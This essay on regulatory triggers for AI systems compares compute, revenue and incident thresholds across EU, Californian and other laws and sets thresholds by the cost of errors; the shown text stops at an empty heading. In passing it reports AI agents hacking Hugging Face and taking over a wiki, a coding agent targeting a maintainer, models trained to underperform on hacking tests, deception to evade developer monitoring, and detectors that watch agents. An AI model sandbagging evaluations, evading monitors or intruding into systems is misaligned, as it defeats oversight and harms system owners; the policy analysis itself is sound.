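# Verifiable triggers for regulatory action against AI systems, and how they fail

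## What a regulatory trigger is, and which ones exist

A regulatory trigger is a condition, written in advance, that permits or requires an authority to act once it is met. Financial supervisors have used triggers for decades. For example, a bank whose capital falls below a set ratio has to cut its dividends, and nobody has to debate again whether the bank seems unsound. Governments have been writing similar conditions for AI systems since 2023. Most concern the size of a model or of the company behind it, and a few concern what the model can do or has already done.

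The reason to fix the condition beforehand is that AI changes quickly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law on advanced AI, calls this an "evidence dilemma". With a trigger, lawmakers agree today on the evidence that would justify a step, and an authority takes the step only if that evidence turns up. Some already has, and Ziosi and colleagues point to models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

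Whether a trigger helps depends on whether an outsider can check its condition and how closely that condition is related to the danger. The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be the least related to the danger.

### The six parts of a trigger

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a fairly complete example. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes how a developer can contest the presumption. Taken apart, the trigger looks like this:

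1. The indicator is the thing the trigger measures. Here it is the amount of computation that went into training.
2. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which a model meets the trigger: 10^25 operations.
3. The rule of evidence settles what counts as proof and who has to supply it. Once the count passes the threshold, the burden falls on the developer, who must demonstrate that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models.
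4. The decision-maker is whoever rules on that evidence, in this case the European Commission.
5. The response is what the authority may or must do. A model in the category carries extra duties, including a duty on its developer to report serious incidents.
6. The release condition is what someone must show for the measure to end. A developer who wins the argument about inferior capabilities gets the model out of the category.

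Few triggers have all six. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, also uses a count of training operations but has no release condition. Since a model's count can only grow, a model that meets the trigger will continue to meet it. A US executive order of June 2026 named an indicator and a decision-maker but left the threshold to be set later. Someone has to fill such gaps eventually, and it is better to do so before dealing with a particular company.

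### False positives, false negatives and gaming

A false positive is a system that meets the trigger but does not pose the danger the rule is meant to prevent. An example would be a model trained with 10^26 operations that is mediocre because its training data was bad.

A false negative occurs when the danger is present but the trigger is not met. For example, a small model that has learned, by imitating a much larger one, to break into computer networks may fall far below any limit on training operations.

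Gaming means changing the indicator, or the evidence for it, without changing the danger it stands for. For instance, a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of hacking ability while leaving the ability in place.

Gaming is part of a broader pattern known as Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s, he observed that statistical relationships in the economy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. When people have something to gain or lose from a measure, it stops tracking what it used to track. This can happen without bad faith. If a developer conscientiously fixes every failure on a published safety test, the model will be safe on that test, but its score will be a less reliable guide than before to how it behaves elsewhere.

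### Three jobs a trigger can do

An entry trigger brings a developer under a law. A reporting trigger requires someone to tell an authority that something has happened. A restriction trigger allows an authority to limit a system, for example by delaying its release or having it switched off. Public debate about AI rules often fails to distinguish these triggers, and a threshold that is sensible for one can be unsuitable for another.

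SB 53 has entry and reporting triggers. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report any "critical safety incident", which the statute defines mostly by deaths, injuries and very large losses. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

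A frontier developer counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The framework has to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore does lead to triggers based on what a model can do, although each company writes them for itself.

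Entry triggers apply before reporting triggers, so an error in the first carries over into the second. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26 operations. If the entry trigger misses a model it should have caught, the state therefore loses some paperwork and may also never learn that something went wrong. The reporting trigger has gaps of its own. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page presenting a bill to toughen SB 53, it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the law's reporting threshold. That includes the best-known one, in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

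Restriction triggers are much rarer. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. This may change. In November 2026 the state government published a plan recommending that California be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced a group of AI safety bills in early December.

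Governments can restrict an AI system even when no trigger has been agreed beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A trigger lets the developer and everyone else know in advance what will bring on a restriction and what will lift it.

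### Why laws count operations and revenue

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while building a model, has one great attraction as an indicator: anyone with the right records can work it out. Engineers use a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

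training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over California's line. (In designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

The number of operations can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second at a realistic level of use, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to perform 10^26. Computing on that scale leaves invoices, electricity bills and machine logs, and two competent auditors with the same records should reach about the same total.

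The developer can also calculate a model's training compute before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. The current law is weaker on outside verification than it could be, because the public reports it requires do not have to state how much compute was used to train a model.

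Revenue is even easier to verify, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. But bargaining did much to set the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. A revenue test also misses a laboratory that spends heavily on research but sells little.

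Neither number measures how a system behaves. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ completely in whether they will help plan an attack, and a company's income doesn't show what its models will do. Both numbers do correlate with dangerous capabilities, which have tended to appear first in the largest models, built by rich companies. Maldonado argues that this correlation is weakening, and the technical part of the argument is persuasive. Better training methods deliver the same capability with less compute. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the compute, for example by distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's outputs. And newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training total doesn't include.

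SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as for the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Distillation is harder to deal with. New York's law originally covered distilled models, as Maldonado recounts, but the March 2026 amendments dropped them and adopted California's wording.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first adopted the figure in 2023. Maldonado identifies xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first to pass it, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of systems would then cover many that are well behind the frontier. The EU can adjust more easily than California,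 because the Commission can amend its thresholds by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). California's annual review produces only a recommendation, which the legislature may ignore.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than compute does. But it would lose most of the convenience of compute, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation would have a reason to make the model perform badly on tests. The EU uses a compute threshold but lets developers argue about their models' capabilities. This looks like a reasonable compromise for an entry trigger, where a false positive mostly leads to unnecessary compliance work. Compute is a tolerable basis for deciding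 who has to do that work, but a very poor reason to shut a system down.

### Triggers in force or proposed in December 2026

California's thresholds have spread to Illinois and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says the Illinois act closely mirrors those of California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by an advocacy group for start-ups, puts the first audits in 2028. KPMG lists New York's act as effective from 1 January 2027. That act differs from California's mostly in minor ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that it exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models with some connection to New York.

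In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) reads the draft Great American AI Act as an attempt to adopt the three states' approach at the federal level. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead relies on a classified test of hacking ability and rules out any mandatory licence.

Several new California bills would go further than SB 53. One of them, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on two others, AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, and replace the revenue test with one based on research spending, so that it would also cover laboratories with little revenue. SB 27 would use a new measure, the share of its computing power that a company devotes to AI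 research and development. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that SB 27 would also let the Office of Emergency Services limit the deployment of frontier models.

| Instrument | Standing | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Applies since August 2025 | More than 10^25 training operations, open to rebuttal | Extra duties, including reports of serious incidents |
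| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations; stricter tier above $500 million in revenue | Published safety information; incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed or operated at least partly in New York | Published safety information; incident reports |
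| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026; voluntary for developers | Result on a classified cyber test, with a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model |
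| China's generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | Applies since November 2025 | Among other tests, fewer than 90% acceptable answers in a sample from a question bank | The service fails its security assessment |
| US Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations | Disclosure of risk mitigation and safety incidents |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | 10^25 training operations; strictest tier above $100 million a year in frontier research spending | Incident reports within 24 hours or one hour; resident evaluators; state emergency orders |
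| California SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Share of computing power spent on AI research and development | Monthly reports; caps on that share; state power to limit deployment |

Only the Chinese standard and the executive order use a test result as the trigger, and the order's test is secret. Nearly every other trigger in the table starts with a count of operations, which determines whom the law covers but not what would justify acting against a particular system. To justify action, an authority needs evidence about the system itself, and there are three main candidates. A benchmark failure is a result on a fixed test that falls on the wrong side of a set threshold because the system shows too little safe behaviour or too much dangerous capability. Observed exploitation is evidence that someone, or the system itself, has used a weakness or capability, in a demonstration or in the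 real world. Cross-model anomaly correlation is the appearance of the same unexpected behaviour in several models more often than chance and their known similarities would explain.

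## Writing a condition that an outsider can check

Whatever kind of evidence a trigger relies on, its wording must mean the same thing to an engineer and a judge. "A serious security failure at an AI developer" is too vague, because two honest people could look at the same break-in and disagree about whether it was serious, or whether it happened at the developer or at one of its suppliers.

### Six questions for the drafter

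Suppose a legislature worries about theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The drafter first has to name an event, such as "a complete copy of the weights reached a machine outside the developer's control," rather than an opinion about many events, such as "inadequate security." The drafter then has to identify who holds the evidence. In this example, the developer and the company it rents computers from hold it, since both can log outgoing traffic. If nobody keeps the logs, or the only holder has no duty to hand them over, no authority will find the condition met, however precise its wording.

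The condition also needs a measuring procedure. An investigator might compare the volume of outgoing data with the size of the weights file, or find the suspected copy and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. A second party can repeat these measurements if the logs and hash are preserved. Measurements of a model's behaviour are harder to repeat, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and developers retire old versions. A condition about behaviour therefore has to specify the version, the settings and the number of attempts, and require the developer to keep a copy of that version.

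The drafter also has to say how much proof is enough. Under the EU AI Act, a provider has 10 days to report a death, and a "reasonable suspicion" that the AI caused it is sufficient, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. That standard is sensible for a report, which the provider can correct later, but it would be a poor one for switching a system off.

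Finally, a condition that uses words like "serious", "material" or "imminent" leaves part of the decision to the judgment of whoever applies it. Legislatures sometimes want this, but they should then say whose judgment counts and what that person must consider.

One can test a draft by giving two assessors the same files on past incidents, keeping them apart and comparing their verdicts. The raw rate of agreement is misleading for a trigger that is rarely met. Say each assessor flags 10 incidents out of 100, and only 5 of these are the same. They still agree on 90 of the 100, because both passed over the same 85. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

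kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A company facing suspension under that wording could fairly complain that much of this agreement would be expected by chance.

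### Precise rules and open standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which get their content before anyone acts, from standards, which get it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of how to choose between them. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use, both for people predicting what the law will require of them and for the official who later has to decide.

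A rule is therefore worth writing if people will use it often enough. If it costs an extra W to write and saves s each time it is used, it becomes cheaper after more than W/s uses. Suppose a technical study costs $2 million and saves $20,000 of expert time per use. It pays for itself after 100 uses.

Frequent use favours a rule over a standard, and every time somebody applies the condition counts, even when it turns out not to be met. Serious AI incidents are rare, but a developer must decide whether it has to report each odd event in its logs. A handful of developers doing this every week would apply the condition 100 times within months. Deadlines favour rules too, because a company with 24 hours to report cannot wait for a court to explain what "serious" means.

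A detailed rule can distinguish harmful from harmless conduct as well as a standard can, though rules are often criticized for failing to do so. Kaplow separates the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how detailed that content is. People are also more likely to act on a rule because they can find out more easily what it requires. For example, a developer can write software to detect a particular log entry, but not to detect danger in general.

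This argument is weakest when the danger is new. In 2020, nobody could have written a good rule about AI agents breaking out of a test environment, but a standard would at least have covered it.

### Three definitions in force

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", in Article 3(49), is close to a pure standard, with no figures. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the terms as undefined or vague and reports broad criticism from industry. The European Commission tried to clarify some of them in draft guidance for providers of high-risk systems, announced in its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice.

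A 2026 incident illustrates how much room this leaves. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own chatter, and the company filed a serious incident report with the Commission. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody had died, infrastructure had kept running, and the takeover of an abandoned wiki falls well short of serious harm to property. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which provision required the report. The timing is equally hard to check, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and the Commission has not said when this one arrived.

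In that case, a vague definition led the company to file a report that it perhaps did not have to file, but a vague definition could as easily lead a company not to report an incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

California's SB 53 has the most quotable figures: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But these figures define a "catastrophic risk". They are not the general threshold for reporting. In the text held by AGORA, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

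- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

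So one injured person is enough if the cause is stolen weights or loss of control. Deception requires no injury, but someone has to judge whether the risk of a disaster has materially increased, without a numerical threshold to go by.

An outsider will find it hard to check any of these verdicts. SB 53 requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not logs or other evidence. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

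The EU's financial sector has a third style of definition. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, makes banks, insurers and similar firms report major computer incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident must first have affected critical services. It then counts as major if it meets at least two of the regulation's thresholds, which include:

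- more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service that supports critical functions;
- an impact in two or more member states;
- costs and losses above €100,000.

Suppose a payment service with 400,000 customers is down for three hours and 50,000 of them cannot pay. That is 12.5% of customers and more than two hours of downtime, so the firm has to report the incident. A firm that cannot count the affected customers must estimate the number from comparable periods, and the rules list which costs to include (overtime, lost revenue) and which to leave out (insurance premiums). Some thresholds are looser, such as the one for reputational impact, which media coverage alone meets. Whether an incident meets that threshold therefore depends partly on whether a journalist noticed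 it.

DORA's figures are checkable largely because a bank has its own records of customers, payments and downtime, whereas an AI developer usually has no records of what people did with its model's answers.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria of this kind would catch real events. They considered 27 candidate factors from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor takes them in order:

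1. Was AI a cause, and how confident can one be?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone extract its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate immediately, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them together.
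5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The verdict is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". They applied the criteria to ten cases:

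| Incident | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users at several companies suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
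| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Reported Israeli military use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
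| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |
| A Russian network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to trace, such as the espionage case. The Moltbook case supports a near-miss criterion. Researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have raised it to level 4 or 5.

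The results for slow, widespread harm are less convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm both escalated at the severity step, which requires level 4. Yet when they used the scale's quantified descriptions, neither reached level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add these up. Presumably the assessors relied on their own judgment to make up the difference, which a checkable condition is supposed to prevent.

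They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk, that other assessors might decide differently, and that they considered the law as of April 2026. They recommend repeating the exercise with several stakeholders. Nearly all ten cases were also already notorious, so the test provides little evidence of how many false positives the criteria would produce in routine use.

They argue that the difficult cases arise because a trigger depends on two layers below it. The bottom layer is data, meaning what each party can detect. The next is definitions, which cover what an incident is, what kinds of harm there are, and whether to count single events or groups. A gap in either layer also affects the trigger's thresholds and logic. For example, if there is no agreed category for emotional dependence on a chatbot, nobody can score its severity, so it will never meet a severity threshold.

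### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues then compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53 and found four drafting patterns that lead to false negatives. They tested their own criteria on the ten cases but did not test the statutes, so this comparison depends on how they read the law. Their reading is mostly sound, with some small mistakes about SB 53.

The first pattern is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model helping someone with a biological weapon, or see the weights leave its servers, and never learn what happened next. Other people may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They argue that reporting should be mandatory because the party that can see the danger early also has the least reason to report it.

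They say SB 53 makes weight theft reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But the mention of property comes from the law's whistleblower section, and the reporting duty covers only death and bodily injury, so the gap is larger than they think. The EU's position is somewhat better than their account of Article 3(49) suggests, since act legal lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights.

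Public health has an established alternative. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza, whether or not the patient recovers or infects anyone else. The drafters decided in advance that one case is alarming enough, so no official has to estimate the danger while an outbreak may be starting. Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion on this list. They would use the criterion where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result.

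The analogy is imperfect because "loss of developer control" has no accepted test like the one laboratories use for smallpox. DORA may be a closer model. Under it, a successful malicious intrusion into a firm's systems counts as a major incident if it *may* lead to data loss, so the firm doesn't have to find out first whether anyone took any data.

The second pattern is assessing incidents one at a time. SB 53's catastrophic-risk figures refer to "a single incident", so small harms from separate incidents are never added together. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might score only 2 or 3 for severity. Under DORA, by contrast, the European Commission requires most firms to check every month for incidents that have happened at least twice in six months with the same apparent root cause, and to treat them as one major incident if together they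 qualify. This works within one firm, but grouping incidents from several AI developers is much harder because no developer can see the others' data.

The third pattern is a threshold that nobody can test in practice. Before a developer can report an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", someone has to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of it in the developer's data. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, proposes agreeing on measurable proxies before an incident happens.

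Gomez and colleagues place SB 53 at the opposite extreme, with figures so exact that they exclude harms falling below them. Their example is a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls short of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. They overstate the role of those figures, since a single bodily injury can be enough to trigger the law. Their example would probably still not qualify, because psychological harm is hard to classify as bodily injury.

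The fourth pattern is using an event-based trigger for a continuous condition. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be met, while one that requires a distinct event would never be. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. With a baseline of 0.07% and a tolerance of 0.02 percentage points (an invented figure), the trigger would be met at 0.09%.

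This would need agreed categories of harm, continuous monitoring and enough data to set a baseline, none of which exists yet. OpenAI's mental-health indicators overlap with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures in conversations with Claude, but the two are not the same. As long as each company defines its own baseline, it can make the condition harder to trigger by choosing a high one.

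Better wording does not remove the detection asymmetry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders that criticises the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for public capacity to verify those declarations. Reports from people outside the companies could help. SB 53 lets members of the public file them, but the state must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

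### Rewriting "serious and immediate danger"

Imagine a law under which an authority may act if an AI model "poses a serious and immediate danger". Here is a checkable version for one kind of danger, with figures that are only illustrative. The condition is met if:

1. the model, or a version derived from it, has entered a computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not any damage followed;
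2. the system supports a service on a published list of critical services, or the model has entered the systems of at least three organisations within 30 days;
3. the developer's logs and the system owner's logs both attribute the commands to the model, or the owner's logs do and the developer has not kept its own;
4. within the past seven days, two testers independent of the developer have each reproduced the intrusion on a replica of the system, with the model's current safeguards on, in at least 3 of 10 attempts.

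Clause 1 replaces "danger" with an event and, like the WHO's list, can be met before any harm occurs. It covers derived versions so that a developer cannot escape it by renaming the model. Clause 2 replaces "serious" with the idea of a critical service, borrowed from DORA. Clause 3 replaces "poses" and is written so that deleting logs works against the developer. Clause 4 replaces "immediate" with a test of whether the model can still do the same thing today. If the developer has fixed the problem, the testers will fail to reproduce it and the condition will not be met.

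The new wording leaves out a good deal. It doesn't cover help with biological weapons, as the old wording did, so each further danger would need its own clauses. The old wording also allowed the authority to act before the first intrusion. An attack that ruins a single company outside the list no longer counts. Most rare behaviour would also go undetected. If the model succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20, a tester making 10 attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing three successes. The model also stays available while the testers build a replica, which takes time.

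A drafter could keep an open clause for dangers nobody thought to list and require a named official to give written reasons for using it. Similarly, the International Health Regulations have countries assess events outside the always-notify list by answering general questions, such as whether the impact is serious and whether the disease could spread abroad. Two officials may well answer these questions differently.

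## Setting the threshold by the cost of false positives and false negatives

However carefully a drafter words a condition, some harmless systems will meet it (false positives) and some dangerous ones will not (false negatives). Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To choose a good threshold, an authority has to know how often each error will happen and decide how bad each one is. The same calculation applies whether the indicator is a test score, a reported attack or a count of incidents.

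### How many alarms are correct

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that meet the trigger, and specificity is the share of harmless systems that do not. When a system meets the trigger, an official wants to know how likely it is to be dangerous. That depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all systems that are dangerous.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 4 of them are truly hazardous. An authority tests all 200 with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

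correct alarms = 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

false alarms = 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

share of alarms that are correct = 3.6 / (3.6 + 9.8) ≈ 27%

The test correctly classifies about 95% of the models, but nearly three-quarters of those it flags are harmless. Harmless models outnumber hazardous ones 49 to 1, so even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for software that watches AI agents for rogue behaviour, reports results for actual detectors. In its test set, 8.1% of the cases were rogue. The best detector, which uses a language model as a judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so 60% of its alarms were correct. A cruder detector caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only 8.9% of its alarms were correct, hardly better than picking cases at random. The best detector's 60% is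 also in large part because rogue cases were common in the test set. If 2% of cases were rogue, as in the example of the 200 models, only 26% of its alarms would be correct.

A common remedy is to run a second test on the flagged models. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, 3.6 × 0.90 = 3.24 hazardous models and 9.8 × 0.05 = 0.49 harmless ones will fail both. Then 87% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the authority catches 81% of the hazardous models instead of 90%.

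Independence is a lot to ask for, though. Both tests might mistake the same harmless habit, such as a taste for playing villains in fiction, for a danger. Say half of the 9.8 false positives have a cause like this and are certain to recur, while the other half have the usual 5% chance of failing again. About 5.1 harmless models then fail both tests, and the share of correct alarms falls to about 39%. An authority that pays for a second opinion should therefore ask for a different method as well as a different tester. (Agreement between several models can mislead in a similar way, because models built from similar data share errors.)

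### When acting is worth the cost

Whether 27% or 39% is high enough depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged system is dangerous, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless system, and C_FN the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP and not acting costs *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

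*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This assumes that acting prevents the whole harm. If a suspension would prevent only half of it, the authority should count only that half in C_FN.

If a miss is twice as bad as an unnecessary delay, the authority should act when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 1/3. A single failed test raises that probability to only 27%, so it is not enough. Failing both tests is enough, even if the tests share errors. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%, which is below the base rate of 2%. The authority should then hold back every model until it passes a test, which is close to a licensing requirement. Passing lowers the probability of danger to about 0.2%, so those models can go ahead.

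The ratio also determines where to put the threshold on the test itself. Imagine the authority could adopt a stricter threshold that flags fewer models, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. If it delays every flagged model, the costs for the 200 releases, counted in unnecessary delays, are:

| Threshold | False positives | Missed hazards | Total cost if a miss equals 2 delays | Total cost if a miss equals 100 delays |
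|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90%, 95%) | 9.8 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 49.8 |
| Stricter (70%, 99%) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 122.0 |

The two thresholds cost the same when a miss costs 9.8 times as much as a delay. If a miss costs only twice as much, the original threshold is worse than having no trigger, since missing all four hazards would cost only as much as eight delays.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same rule to calculate how much testing a release should require. Its example is a regulator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a delay and who, before testing, thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the harm would occur once in 100 attempts, a clean result must be based on at least 915 attempts. The minimum rises to 9,204 if the harm would occur once in 1,000 attempts, and to 92,097 if it would occur once in 10,000. Existing practice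 can comfortably manage 915 attempts but not 92,097.

People rarely agree on the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs, partly because they bear different costs themselves. A developer whose harmless model is held up in review loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and its customers lose a useful tool. If a dangerous model gets through, many of the victims may never have dealt with the developer, which is unlikely to pay for all the damage. A developer thinking only of itself will therefore choose a lower ratio than the public would. Officials have skewed incentives too, since people will blame them for a disaster but seldom notice the benefits lost to a delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split over which companies to audit, because stakeholders differ in how far they will tolerate burdensome audits versus dangerous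 systems that are under-audited.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether an error has occurred. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) describes a hypothetical fund that pays a country after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. Nineteen people die within three weeks, and the 20th dies a week later, after the outbreak has ended. The investors may consider the payout a false positive, but the country still has to pay for its response. The equivalent for an AI trigger would be a suspension that begins after the developer has fixed the fault.

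### When nobody knows the base rate

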